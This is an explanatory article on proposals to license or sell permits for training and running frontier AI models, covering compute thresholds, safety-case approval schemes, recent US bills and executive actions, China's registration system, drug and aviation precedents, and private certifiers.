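# Licences and Tradable Permits to Run Advanced AI Systems

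## What it means to license, sell or trade the right to run an AI system

A licence to run an advanced AI system is official permission to train or operate a model above a stated threshold, and anyone who does so without it breaks the law. Governments already grant this kind of permission for driving, broadcasting, banking and emitting carbon dioxide. Since 2023, company heads, legislators and researchers have proposed something similar for the most powerful AI models, and a few of them would let holders sell the permission. In some proposals, a company gets a licence by passing a safety review. In others, the state caps the total computing that all developers together may use, and they buy and sell shares of it.

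Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known early call for AI licensing when he asked the US Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could also revoke those licences. Tom Wheeler argued against him in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Wheeler had run one of the largest licensing programmes in the United States as chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. Much of the later debate concerns points that Altman or Wheeler raised.

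### The vocabulary

A licence is primarily a way to exclude people from an activity. Wheeler traces the idea to the 1217 revision of Magna Carta, under which nobody could transfer crown lands without a licence. In 1552 Parliament required alehouses to have licences in order to control "abuses and disorders", which gave publicans both a protected trade and a duty to keep order in it. Driving licences work the same way today. Only people who pass the test may drive, and they can lose their licence if they drive drunk.

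A permit is a licence that comes in units. Some councils sell residents visitor parking vouchers, each good for one car for one day, so a household with two visiting cars for a day uses two vouchers. The cap is the total number of permits for a given period, so if the council prints 5,000 vouchers a year, the cap is 5,000.

The European Union has run caps and permits on an industrial scale since 2005. Regulators there limit the total carbon emissions of the industries covered and distribute permits up to that limit, and a firm that can cut its emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that cannot. At first the regulators issued too many and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47%, according to Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. (That is the whole fall, including whatever other climate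 policies contributed.)

Christoph wants the equivalent for AI, with permits denominated in compute. Compute is the computation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. Like household electricity, compute is invisible but can be metered and billed. Cloud companies already charge by the hour for each specialised chip a customer uses. An analysis in Tech Policy Press describes compute as measurable, and knowable before training begins, but treats it only as a screen for risk. A developer can keep a training run just under a compute threshold, better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and cheap adjustments after training can change what a model can do.

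External harm is expected damage to others that the developer does not pay for. Similarly, a household that holds a party with loud music at two in the morning does not compensate its neighbours for the sleep they lose.

Licence rent is the extra profit a holder earns because others are kept out, as when the only café allowed inside a railway station charges more than the cafés across the road. Wheeler thinks such rent came to dominate his own field. In his account, spectrum licences created quasi-monopolies, whose owners turned economic power into political power and used it to protect their licences. He is one former official and offers no figures, but he had direct access to the files.

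### Three choices that separate the schemes

A legislator who sets up a licence has to decide whether to issue it to everyone who qualifies or limit the number, whether holders can transfer it, and whether it is a privilege the state can withdraw or a piece of property. Few of the eight possible combinations exist, partly because resale has little point when any qualified applicant can get a licence directly from the state.

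| Licence | Number | Transfer | Legal character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Open to all who qualify | None | Privilege, which a court can withdraw |
| Broadcasting licence (US) | Limited by room on the airwaves | Only if the regulator consents | Privilege for a fixed term, renewable |
| Emissions permit (EU) | Capped | Free | Trades like property, but the state decides how many to issue in future |
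| Taxi medallion (New York) | Capped | By sale to another qualified owner | Close to property: owners borrow against it |

These choices do much to determine whom a developer would answer to. Under an open licence, a developer has to satisfy the examiner. A cap also makes developers compete with each other, because a permit held by one company is unavailable to the rest. If holders can sell their permits, the price matters too, and a company that would rather not run a large model this year has a reason to sell. Property rights make safety rules harder to enforce, because a holder who has paid a great deal for a permit will fight hard, in court and in the legislature, when the state tries to take it back.

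The third choice is also less firm than it looks in a statute, because a licence can become more like property while the statute still calls it a privilege. In law, American broadcasters hold their licences as a privilege, which originally carried expectations about diversity of voices, competition and fairness. Wheeler describes how the industry had these expectations weakened or removed over the years.

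### Why anyone proposes this for AI

The economic case starts from external harm. A developer gains by moving first, while other people bear part of the risk, so each developer moves faster than developers and the public would choose if they decided together.

In a hypothetical example, two developers are each about to finish a model, and each can release it now or spend another six months testing it. The market is worth 100. They split it evenly if both release now or both test first, but if only one releases now, that developer takes 70 and the other gets 30. Each early release also causes expected damage of 40, of which the developer bears 10 through lawsuits and lost customers, and outsiders bear the other 30.

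If its rival waits, a developer earns 50 by waiting too and 60 by rushing (70 less the 10 it pays). If its rival rushes, the developer earns 30 by waiting and 40 by rushing. Rushing is better either way, so both rush. Each earns 40, when it would have earned 50 if both had waited, and the public bears 60 in damage that the developers don't pay for.

The example shows how the head of an AI company can sincerely want a slowdown and still not slow down alone. It also shows roughly what a remedy has to do. Whatever its rival does, a developer gains 20 from rushing, before paying for any damage, so it will wait if rushing costs it more than 20. A licence that the state withholds until the tests are complete would be enough, as would a sufficiently expensive permit or a court that could make the developer pay the full 40.

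Licences would be much less necessary if courts could deal with the harm AI systems cause. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that they cannot. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay for the full harm it might cause. The piece also repeats press reports, based on a draft prospectus, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. If those figures are roughly right, a pause would be very expensive for the company, and the temptation to rush is larger than in the example above.

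Some developers talk as if they were caught in this position. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down. One would expect this from a company that dislikes the pace but would lose too much by slowing down alone, or from a leading company that hopes for rules its smaller rivals will struggle to meet. His statement doesn't show which explanation is right.

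The argument also overlooks benefits that the developer cannot charge for, such as a cure that other firms copy. Rapid AI development may bring such benefits, in which case delay would also harm people outside the company. External harm is a reason for some restraint, but it is harder to determine how much. Economists have tried to do so with formal models of races.

### Computing power and permission to use it

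Developers already buy compute, but that trade is different from the one these proposals describe. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, describes a clumsy process in which an executive telephones a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or CoreWeave and asks for a price. Paul Milgrom, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on auction design, has joined with the company OneChronos to build an exchange where any buyer could also resell compute. Bidders would submit packages of requirements. One might want newer chips but accept more hours on older ones at a discount, or insist on an uninterrupted stretch of time. The exchange would look for the best allocation across all the bids at once.

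Someone who buys on such an exchange gets time on a chip. The purchase doesn't include official permission to train any particular system, which in most cases isn't needed today. The buyer would have to get a compute permit separately, just as a motorist needs a driving licence as well as petrol. The two prices could move independently. If chips became plentiful while the cap stayed the same, chip time would get cheaper and permits would get more expensive.

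American law already demands both for some remote access to advanced chips. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on such access, which the law firm Jones Day explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A supplier needs an export licence if it knows that its hardware will give companies tied to China, or to certain other listed countries, remote access to computing that exceeds 12 million on an official index of processing performance, counted across one data centre or several linked ones. Operators who already provide such access have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence to continue. The requirement depends on who the customer is and how much computing it can reach, not on the safety of the model.

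### The law in December 2026

The leading frontier developers, companies whose models are at or near the highest capability yet reached, are based in the United States, where no federal law requires a general licence to train or run a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered after classified tests of their hacking ability. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to an article in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without backing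 from a statute.

Later events made some observers doubt that the arrangement was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, and the company suspended access to them. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Anthropic's account in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, which Altman publicly said was at the government's request. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concludes that the administration now runs a de facto licensing regime. In a July CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

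Conner works for an advocacy group opposed to the administration, but his central claim, that OpenAI held back a launch because officials asked, rests on Altman's own statement. Even so, the arrangement doesn't seem to qualify as a licence. A licensing system has a standard that applicants can read and a decision they can challenge, and the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. A developer in this position answers to the White House without being able to read the standard it has to meet.

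The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the opposite case, with public terms and no compulsion. Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Each company undertakes to

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
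- give an internal team the job of checking those controls;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) notes that it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the event without signing. The accord has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord differs from a licence mainly in that a signatory that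 misses these deadlines keeps every right it had before, whereas a licensed company could lose the right to operate.

Several bills in Congress would go further, and most of them would create a power to block models. Delay favours the developer under a blocking power, because a model is legal until someone stops it, but hurts the developer under a licence, because the model is illegal until an official approves it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is much closer to a blocking power than to a licence. According to the law firm Baker Botts's summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It could do so only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act in the House would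 also let the government halt dangerous models, and Senate negotiators want a similar power, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the bill that comes closest to a true licence. It would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The head of the department would decide what counts as advanced and could change the definition over time (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would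 Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The bill had poor odds when its sponsors announced it in September. Democrats have since won control of the incoming Congress, but it is unclear whether the party's moderates would vote for it.

None of these federal proposals had become law by late November, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam writes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Some US states have imposed duties to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo audits, and China makes providers register certain AI services. A search of the news up to early December 2026 found no jurisdiction that sells permission to run an AI system or allows it to be traded, and no bill that would do either. Most of that news was American, so the finding is less certain for other countries.

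## Licences earned by meeting safety conditions

Under most proposals, a developer gets an AI licence by showing that it meets a set of safety conditions, and its competitors can get one in the same way. The licence is not for sale, though a developer can spend money on better evidence that it meets the conditions. This arrangement, known as approval regulation, already applies to drug companies and aircraft makers, which can't put a product on the market until an official has examined the evidence and accepted it.

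### From the 2023 proposals to the present bills

Like Altman, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked the Senate for a licensing regime in 2023, according to *Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024), a detailed design for an American licensing system. In July of that year, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them employees of AI companies, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which listed licensing among the ways to enforce safety standards. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would require developers to hold a licence and, as a condition of holding it, to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting.

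The same people have since put forward milder or narrower ideas. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill, which would make developers of the largest models submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, with steep daily fines for those who refuse. Developers would have to hand over what the department asks for, including code and training data, but they wouldn't have to obtain a finding that the model is safe. Anderljung co-wrote a 2024 paper on safety cases, the kind of evidence on which an approval would rest.

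OpenAI testified in May 2026 in support of an Illinois bill that requires safety plans and outside audits but no licence, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). In September, Altman agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Altman may still favour a licensing agency, but his company has put its recent effort into rules that wouldn't create one.

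The two most complete designs, Salvador's and *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* by the campaign group ControlAI, come from outside Congress. ControlAI's is a short brief for US lawmakers, with another version for other countries.

### The threshold

Any licensing law needs a threshold below which nobody has to apply, and ControlAI proposes several. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train. A cloud company or data centre would need a compute licence if its machines could perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the application's purpose.

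The second of these thresholds, 10^17 FLOP per second, is surprisingly low. A data centre running at exactly that speed would need just over three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Roughly 100 of the Nvidia H100 chips that developers were buying in 2024 would be enough to cross the threshold, and they would cost about $3 million at $30,000 each. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports only from clusters a thousand times as powerful. ControlAI presumably wants to stop developers from splitting a large training run among many small sites, but its rule would also cover many university and company machines that nobody suspects of misuse.

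Salvador sets a single threshold of 10^26 FLOP. No known model had reached it when he wrote, though the compute used for the largest models was growing more than fourfold each year. He admits that a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. By his figures, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so the cost of a given capability falls by roughly three quarters each year. A model that cost $150 million to train in 2024 would therefore cost about $600,000 in 2028, close to the published forecast of $1 million that Salvador cites.

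The regulator has a reason to lower the threshold as better algorithms let developers train dangerous models below it, but also a reason to raise it as cheaper chips let small companies afford to cross it. Blumenthal and Hawley's bill would make adjustment slow, because changing the definition would require a joint resolution of Congress. ControlAI would let a board of experts set the thresholds.

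Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think this approach targets the wrong thing. They point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which performed better the more compute it used while answering a question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. It is also unclear what counts as training. A developer may generate artificial training data with another model, or restart a failed run from halfway, and the law would have to specify whether that compute counts towards the total.

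They would instead apply the law to companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. They take no position on whether those companies should need a licence. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 combines the two tests, according to Baker Botts. A developer would be covered only if its models were very large and it met a financial test: annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Revenue and spending are easier to audit than FLOP, and thresholds based on them don't become outdated as algorithms improve. However, a small team that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would not be covered.

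The trigger and the thing licensed need not be the same, and the two detailed schemes differ on both:

| Licence | Who needs it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, training | Developers training above 10^25 FLOP | An activity |
| ControlAI, compute | Data centres and cloud companies above 10^17 FLOP per second | A company and its hardware |
| ControlAI, application | Anyone building on a licensed model | A use of the model |
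| *Certified Safe* | Developers planning to train above 10^26 FLOP | The model itself, with a separate permission to train it |

If a licence covers a single model, the developer must apply again for each new one. ControlAI doesn't specify whether a developer needs a new training licence for every run. The answer greatly affects the cost of licensing and how often the regulator can review the developer's work.

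### The application and the safety case

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, argues that developers should need permission to train a model as well as to release it, because a competing country could steal a powerful model from a badly protected data centre long before anyone applied to release it. He suggests that Microsoft might hold one licence for its data centres, and OpenAI a second to train a model there and a third to release it.

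Salvador's procedure also starts before training. The developer tells the regulator, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, how much compute it plans to use. If the figure is above the line, it applies for authorisation to train, and the application covers

- the model's design, its training data and the planned release;
- the timetable, with the compute for each stage;
- a forecast of what the model will be able to do at set points during training;
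- the safety measures;
- the security of every site that will hold the model.

The regulator controls training mainly through the developer's forecast. At set points during training, the developer tests the unfinished model and compares the results with its forecast. If the model exceeds the forecast, the developer has to revise its predictions and, where necessary, tighten security. The regulator can halt the run in extreme cases, such as when the model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through. Salvador expects fairly honest predictions, because a developer that forecasts too high pays for precautions it doesn't need and one that forecasts too low risks a halt. But a cautious developer might still forecast too high. He also allows wide margins for unusually novel models, which are the ones the regulator knows least about.

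During the months of training, the two sides write down the requirements that the finished model must be shown to meet. Salvador borrows this step from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose requirements are extremely specific. For example, an airliner's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard ones because parts of its design were new.

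The developer then runs the agreed tests and puts together a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Suppose the claim is that a public chatbot will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer might split this into three smaller claims, each needing its own experiments: the model refuses such requests, users can't easily get round the refusals, and staff will notice and block anyone who keeps trying. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones. Salvador wants to make it harder for developers to cheat the tests as Volkswagen did when it fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only in the laboratory.

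Salvador acknowledges that the scheme is weakest in its safety requirements, and he classes both writing a complete list of them and proving that a model meets them among the deep difficulties. The FAA's list draws on decades of experience with aircraft, but nobody has comparable experience with AI, and Smith describes the science of testing these models as being in its infancy. A licensing law passed today would require developers to pass the existing tests, which may not be the right ones for establishing safety.

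### The decision

Salvador gives the licensing decision to a board of officials and independent experts, which can refuse at every stage up to the final approval. ControlAI would set up an independent agency led by several commissioners with staggered terms. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Smith considers giving the job to the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls on chips, or the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and already guards nuclear secrets. He thinks speed may be the licensing body's most important attribute, wherever it sits.

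The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. The US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. A 2024 bill from Senator Mitt Romney would have given the government 90 days to review a frontier model's safeguards, with a "presumption of approval", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024). An overworked regulator lets models through under such a presumption but holds them all up without one, which gives developers a reason to lobby for more staff at the agency.

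Under ControlAI's proposal, a new product would automatically receive an application licence if it was substantially similar to a licensed one and had no significant upgrade in capability. This would spare the agency from reviewing thousands of routine applications, but it would also give applicants a reason to describe every change as insignificant.

Funding affects whom the regulator listens to. ControlAI proposes charging fees to the regulated companies, citing the FDA as its model. According to Salvador, fees supplied about $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. But the FDA oversees around 20,000 prescription drugs from many companies, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. With so few payers, losing any one of them would noticeably reduce the agency's income. Congress could avoid much of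 the problem by setting a fixed levy that didn't depend on how many licences the agency granted.

### Conditions, renewal and appeal

In Salvador's scheme, an approved model comes with a document that lists where and how the developer may deploy it. Any other deployment is illegal, including unapproved use inside the company. The developer must keep testing the model with the latest methods, report harmful incidents and near misses, and tell the regulator when it retrains the model to fix a fault. The approval has no renewal date because Salvador thinks frontier models change too quickly for one to be useful. When he wrote, developers were replacing their models every year or two. The regulator can still inspect the company at any time, and can fine it or withdraw the approval.

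ControlAI's licensing proposal includes outright bans, which apply even below the compute thresholds. No system may surpass human intelligence in general tasks, and none may be released without a robust safety case. The most immediate ban is on AI systems improving or developing other AI systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe frontier developers as "avidly attempting" to automate large parts of AI research, so a company that accepted ControlAI's licence would have to give up work it is doing now. ControlAI's version for other countries adds that a regulator could prosecute a violator and delete its systems.

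Neither version provides for an appeal. Senate negotiators have considered a power to block releases under which companies could challenge a decision in federal court, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how such rules would fare in American courts, Mark and Scher (2025) see little danger from the constitutional right to due process, but they advise regulators to state exactly what a developer is entitled to, and from when. A company that has spent $1 billion on training under an official authorisation will argue that it has acquired some right to a fair hearing on release.

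### China's registration system

China has required permission for some AI services since 15 August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. The measures cover services for the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots. The provider files with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing includes a report on the provider's own safety tests, the rules its staff followed in labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews the filing and sends it to the national regulator, which makes the final decision.

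A technical standard from February 2024 sets the pass marks. The provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and has registered more since.

China officially calls this a filing, but it works like a licence because a provider that isn't on the register can't lawfully offer its service to the public. The requirement covers only public services, so a company can train a model of any size and use it internally without approval. The tests mostly cover what the model says, especially about politics, rather than whether it could break into computer systems or help someone make a weapon. China has therefore shown that a state with numerical pass marks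 can process hundreds of applications, but what it tests for is much easier to measure than catastrophic risk.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Aviation supplies Salvador's favourite statistic: only two people died in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. It is an impressive record, but a poor measure of what certification achieves. Pilot training and air traffic control contributed too, and there is no comparison with a country that has similar airlines and no certification. The count also leaves out crashes abroad. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of them crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Salvador himself recounts that Boeing persuaded the FAA to waive one requirement for that aircraft and hid what it knew about unsafe systems. (A collision near Washington in January 2025 has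 since killed another 67 people, though that was a failure to keep aircraft apart, not one of aircraft design.)

Economists have studied drugs much more closely. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In a 1973 paper, Sam Peltzman used data from before the law to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on market size, and then projected that relationship forward. The projection gave no reason to expect a fall, but the number of new drugs dropped from roughly 40 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs would have been mostly useless.

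His method assumes that nothing else changed in 1962, which is doubtful. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain in 1978 and found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, but more so in America. So regulation probably explains part of the decline, and scientific difficulty another part. Thomas later studied individual companies and found that small firms lost much of their research productivity, while large firms lost little and gained sales because they had fewer competitors.

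The benefits are harder to count because they are disasters that didn't happen. In 1937 a firm sold a liquid medicine after checking only its taste, look and smell. More than 100 people died from the antifreeze in it, and the 1938 law followed. The FDA declined to approve thalidomide, and the drug caused 17 cases of birth defects in the United States. These cases strongly support having some approval process, while Peltzman's numbers are evidence about a later, stricter one.

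On delay, Salvador cites an analysis of all FDA approvals from 1980 to 2022, in which the median review time fell from 32.5 months to 11, even as the number of approved drugs rose. It seems that an agency can get faster with money and practice. But 11 months is a very long time in AI, where Salvador thinks no company's lead lasts longer than a year. The figure also excludes the clinical trials before the review, which can take a decade.

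Opponents of these licences prefer to compare them with nuclear power. Builders of American reactors traditionally needed one permit to construct the plant and a separate licence to run it, so a company could face new objections to a reactor it had already paid for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded in 1989 with a combined licence that settles most questions before building starts. Salvador accepts that approval regulation held back nuclear energy, though he notes that weak growth in electricity generation may have mattered as well. His own scheme has the same two stages. The regulator and the developer would work out the tests while the model trains, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because he expects them to finish somewhat after training ends, when the developer has already spent the money.

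If AI followed the pattern of drugs, developers would test more and release fewer systems, later, and large companies would cope best. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how bad the prevented harms would have been, which the drug studies don't help estimate.

### Whether incumbents want a licence to keep rivals out

The most common objection is based on the last of those effects. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that a strong industry will try to use the state to control entry. He saw regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, as the normal result. Altman's 2023 request fits the theory well, because the head of a leading company was asking for a rule that would make it illegal to compete with him without permission. Wheeler's warning at Brookings comes from the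 same tradition.

Advocates reply that the thresholds exempt companies that train only small models, and that a company able to spend $1 billion on a training run can also afford lawyers. Salvador therefore considers the burden on newcomers a shallow problem. He notes that Elon Musk's xAI was worth $24 billion before it had launched a product. He would subsidise newcomers who need help, as Anderljung and colleagues had suggested.

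That reply has merit, but its strength depends on the threshold. The Illinois bill applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Shaw Local reports that the head of a start-up coalition complained that the bill's audits would burden small firms with few or no lawyers, but the bill doesn't cover those firms. A compute threshold protects small firms much less, because it reaches smaller firms every year unless someone raises it. ControlAI's application licence has no size exemption, so a two-person company that built a tutoring program on a licensed model would need its own licence, even if approval came automatically.

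A subtler version of the objection would remain even with exemptions. Salvador acknowledges research on the FDA which finds that larger and older producers tend to get faster approvals and face a lighter burden of proof. This can happen without corruption, because officials know these companies and have seen their earlier work. It disadvantages the firms that matter most for competition, which are those large enough to challenge the leaders but applying for the first time.

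Wheeler's other main argument weakens his warning about monopoly. He expects free, openly published models to flourish outside the licensing system, like the pirate radio station his agency once found running from a laptop in a Brooklyn attic. If these models are good enough for most purposes, licensed companies can't charge much extra, and the licence rent is small. Both of his points can be right only if customers will pay a premium for the very best models. Licensed companies would then earn the rent from those models, while the danger would come from less capable unlicensed ones.

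Recent events don't look much like companies capturing regulation to keep competitors out. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill, which imposes duties on them but not on their smaller competitors, and Anthropic's own draft federal bill doesn't include a licence. That draft would override some state laws, however, and a company can shape regulation to suit itself without keeping competitors out.

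### Licensing and free speech

In the United States, a licence might also conflict with the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, rules that stop people from speaking until an official agrees. In the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein that he needed an arms-export licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal court held in 1996 that his source code was speech, but the dispute never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

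Mark and Scher think that First Amendment protection for AI depends on which part of a system the licence covers. The training algorithms are probably protected, because people write them, read them and teach them in universities. The case for protecting the weights, the enormous table of numbers that training produces, is weaker. No one uses weights to express an idea to anyone else, and they resemble the machine-readable code that, on Mark and Scher's reading, the appeal court in Bernstein's case declined to extend protection to.

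Opponents of regulation can answer that this division makes no sense for a language model, which exists to produce language. They can also argue that the Supreme Court has protected foreign propaganda because Americans have a right to receive it, and that it would be strange if they had a weaker right to read what a chatbot writes. Mark and Scher largely accept the point about output. They expect courts to treat what people write with a model as those people's speech, and they leave open whether a model could ever have rights of its own.

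Free-speech protection wouldn't automatically defeat a licence, however. Mark and Scher believe courts would probably allow a requirement that models be approved, treating it as an administrative prior restraint, a milder category that is lawful if the procedure is fair. A judge might be less easily satisfied than they are, since both favour restrictions on dangerous AI and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe.

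The leading precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board whose approval was needed to show a film. The Supreme Court required such a censor to decide quickly, a court to review the decision promptly, and the censor itself to go to court and bear the burden of proof. Later cases have relaxed the last requirement for ordinary business licences. Anthropic's draft bill, under which the government has to persuade a judge before it can stop a model, would meet all three fairly easily. Salvador's scheme puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is the feature most open to challenge if a court decides that releasing a model is speech.

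ControlAI's compute licence is the least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher think the amendment does not cover chips and data centres, so a government that licensed only the hardware could avoid most of this challenge.

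## Private bodies licensed to certify AI developers

The regulator in Salvador's scheme would need staff who understand frontier models well enough to write the tests. Under other proposals, private firms would do that work, and the state would license them instead of the developers. A private certifier, in this sense, is a non-government body that the state authorises to set standards for developers and check that they comply. Private garages in Britain have a more limited role, since the government authorises them to carry out the annual roadworthiness test for vehicles but not to write it.

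### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, sets out the most ambitious version of this idea, which they first described in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Clark works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments treat frontier developers.

They see two faults in the present approach. The first is that officials can't turn a goal such as non-discrimination into technical requirements quickly enough, so governments leave the detail to standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The second is that engineers from the industry write most of those bodies' standards, and some of what they decide is political. Under ISO's standard for managing AI, a company sets its own objectives, such as fairness, and has to work out for itself what fairness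 requires.

Under this scheme, the government sets the goal that regulation must achieve. The goal can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private certifiers, which may be companies or non-profits, get a licence by showing that their methods meet this goal. Every developer must sign a contract with a licensed certifier, which can impose requirements and collect fines. A developer that dislikes its certifier can switch to another.

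A certifier of driverless cars might take data from a manufacturer's vehicles and run software over it to find risky driving. The government could oversee certifiers without understanding their software, by comparing the accident rates of each certifier's clients. It could then suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a certifier whose clients' cars crashed too often. In theory, all certifiers meet the same safety target, so they compete only on cost and efficiency. Investors then have a reason to fund better testing tools, which Hadfield and Clark doubt government engineers would produce.

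Biological weapons are a much harder case, because the government can't count attacks and compare one certifier's clients with another's. Here the certifiers would be red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would license those whose work justified high confidence that the model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. Hadfield and Clark still describe this as regulation by outcome, but the experts would be judging the tests. The state would therefore need some of the expertise it had hoped to get from the market, though it might need less than if it did the testing itself, since a panel that compares five testing companies is smaller than an agency that tests every model.

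The same certifiers could work in many countries. In one example, seven certifiers check face-recognition software by three different methods. One country licenses all seven, another licenses six and a third licenses four. A developer chooses a certifier licensed in the countries where it wants to sell, and the governments don't have to agree on common rules. Hadfield and Clark accept that a developer might instead lobby a strict country to license the certifier it already uses.

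### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes optional certification. To encourage developers to join, it would protect certified developers from tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed) when customers misuse their models. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write thousands of convincing fake letters from a bank. The victims could still sue the fraudster, but they could sue the chatbot's developer for failing to prevent the fraud only if the developer was uncertified.

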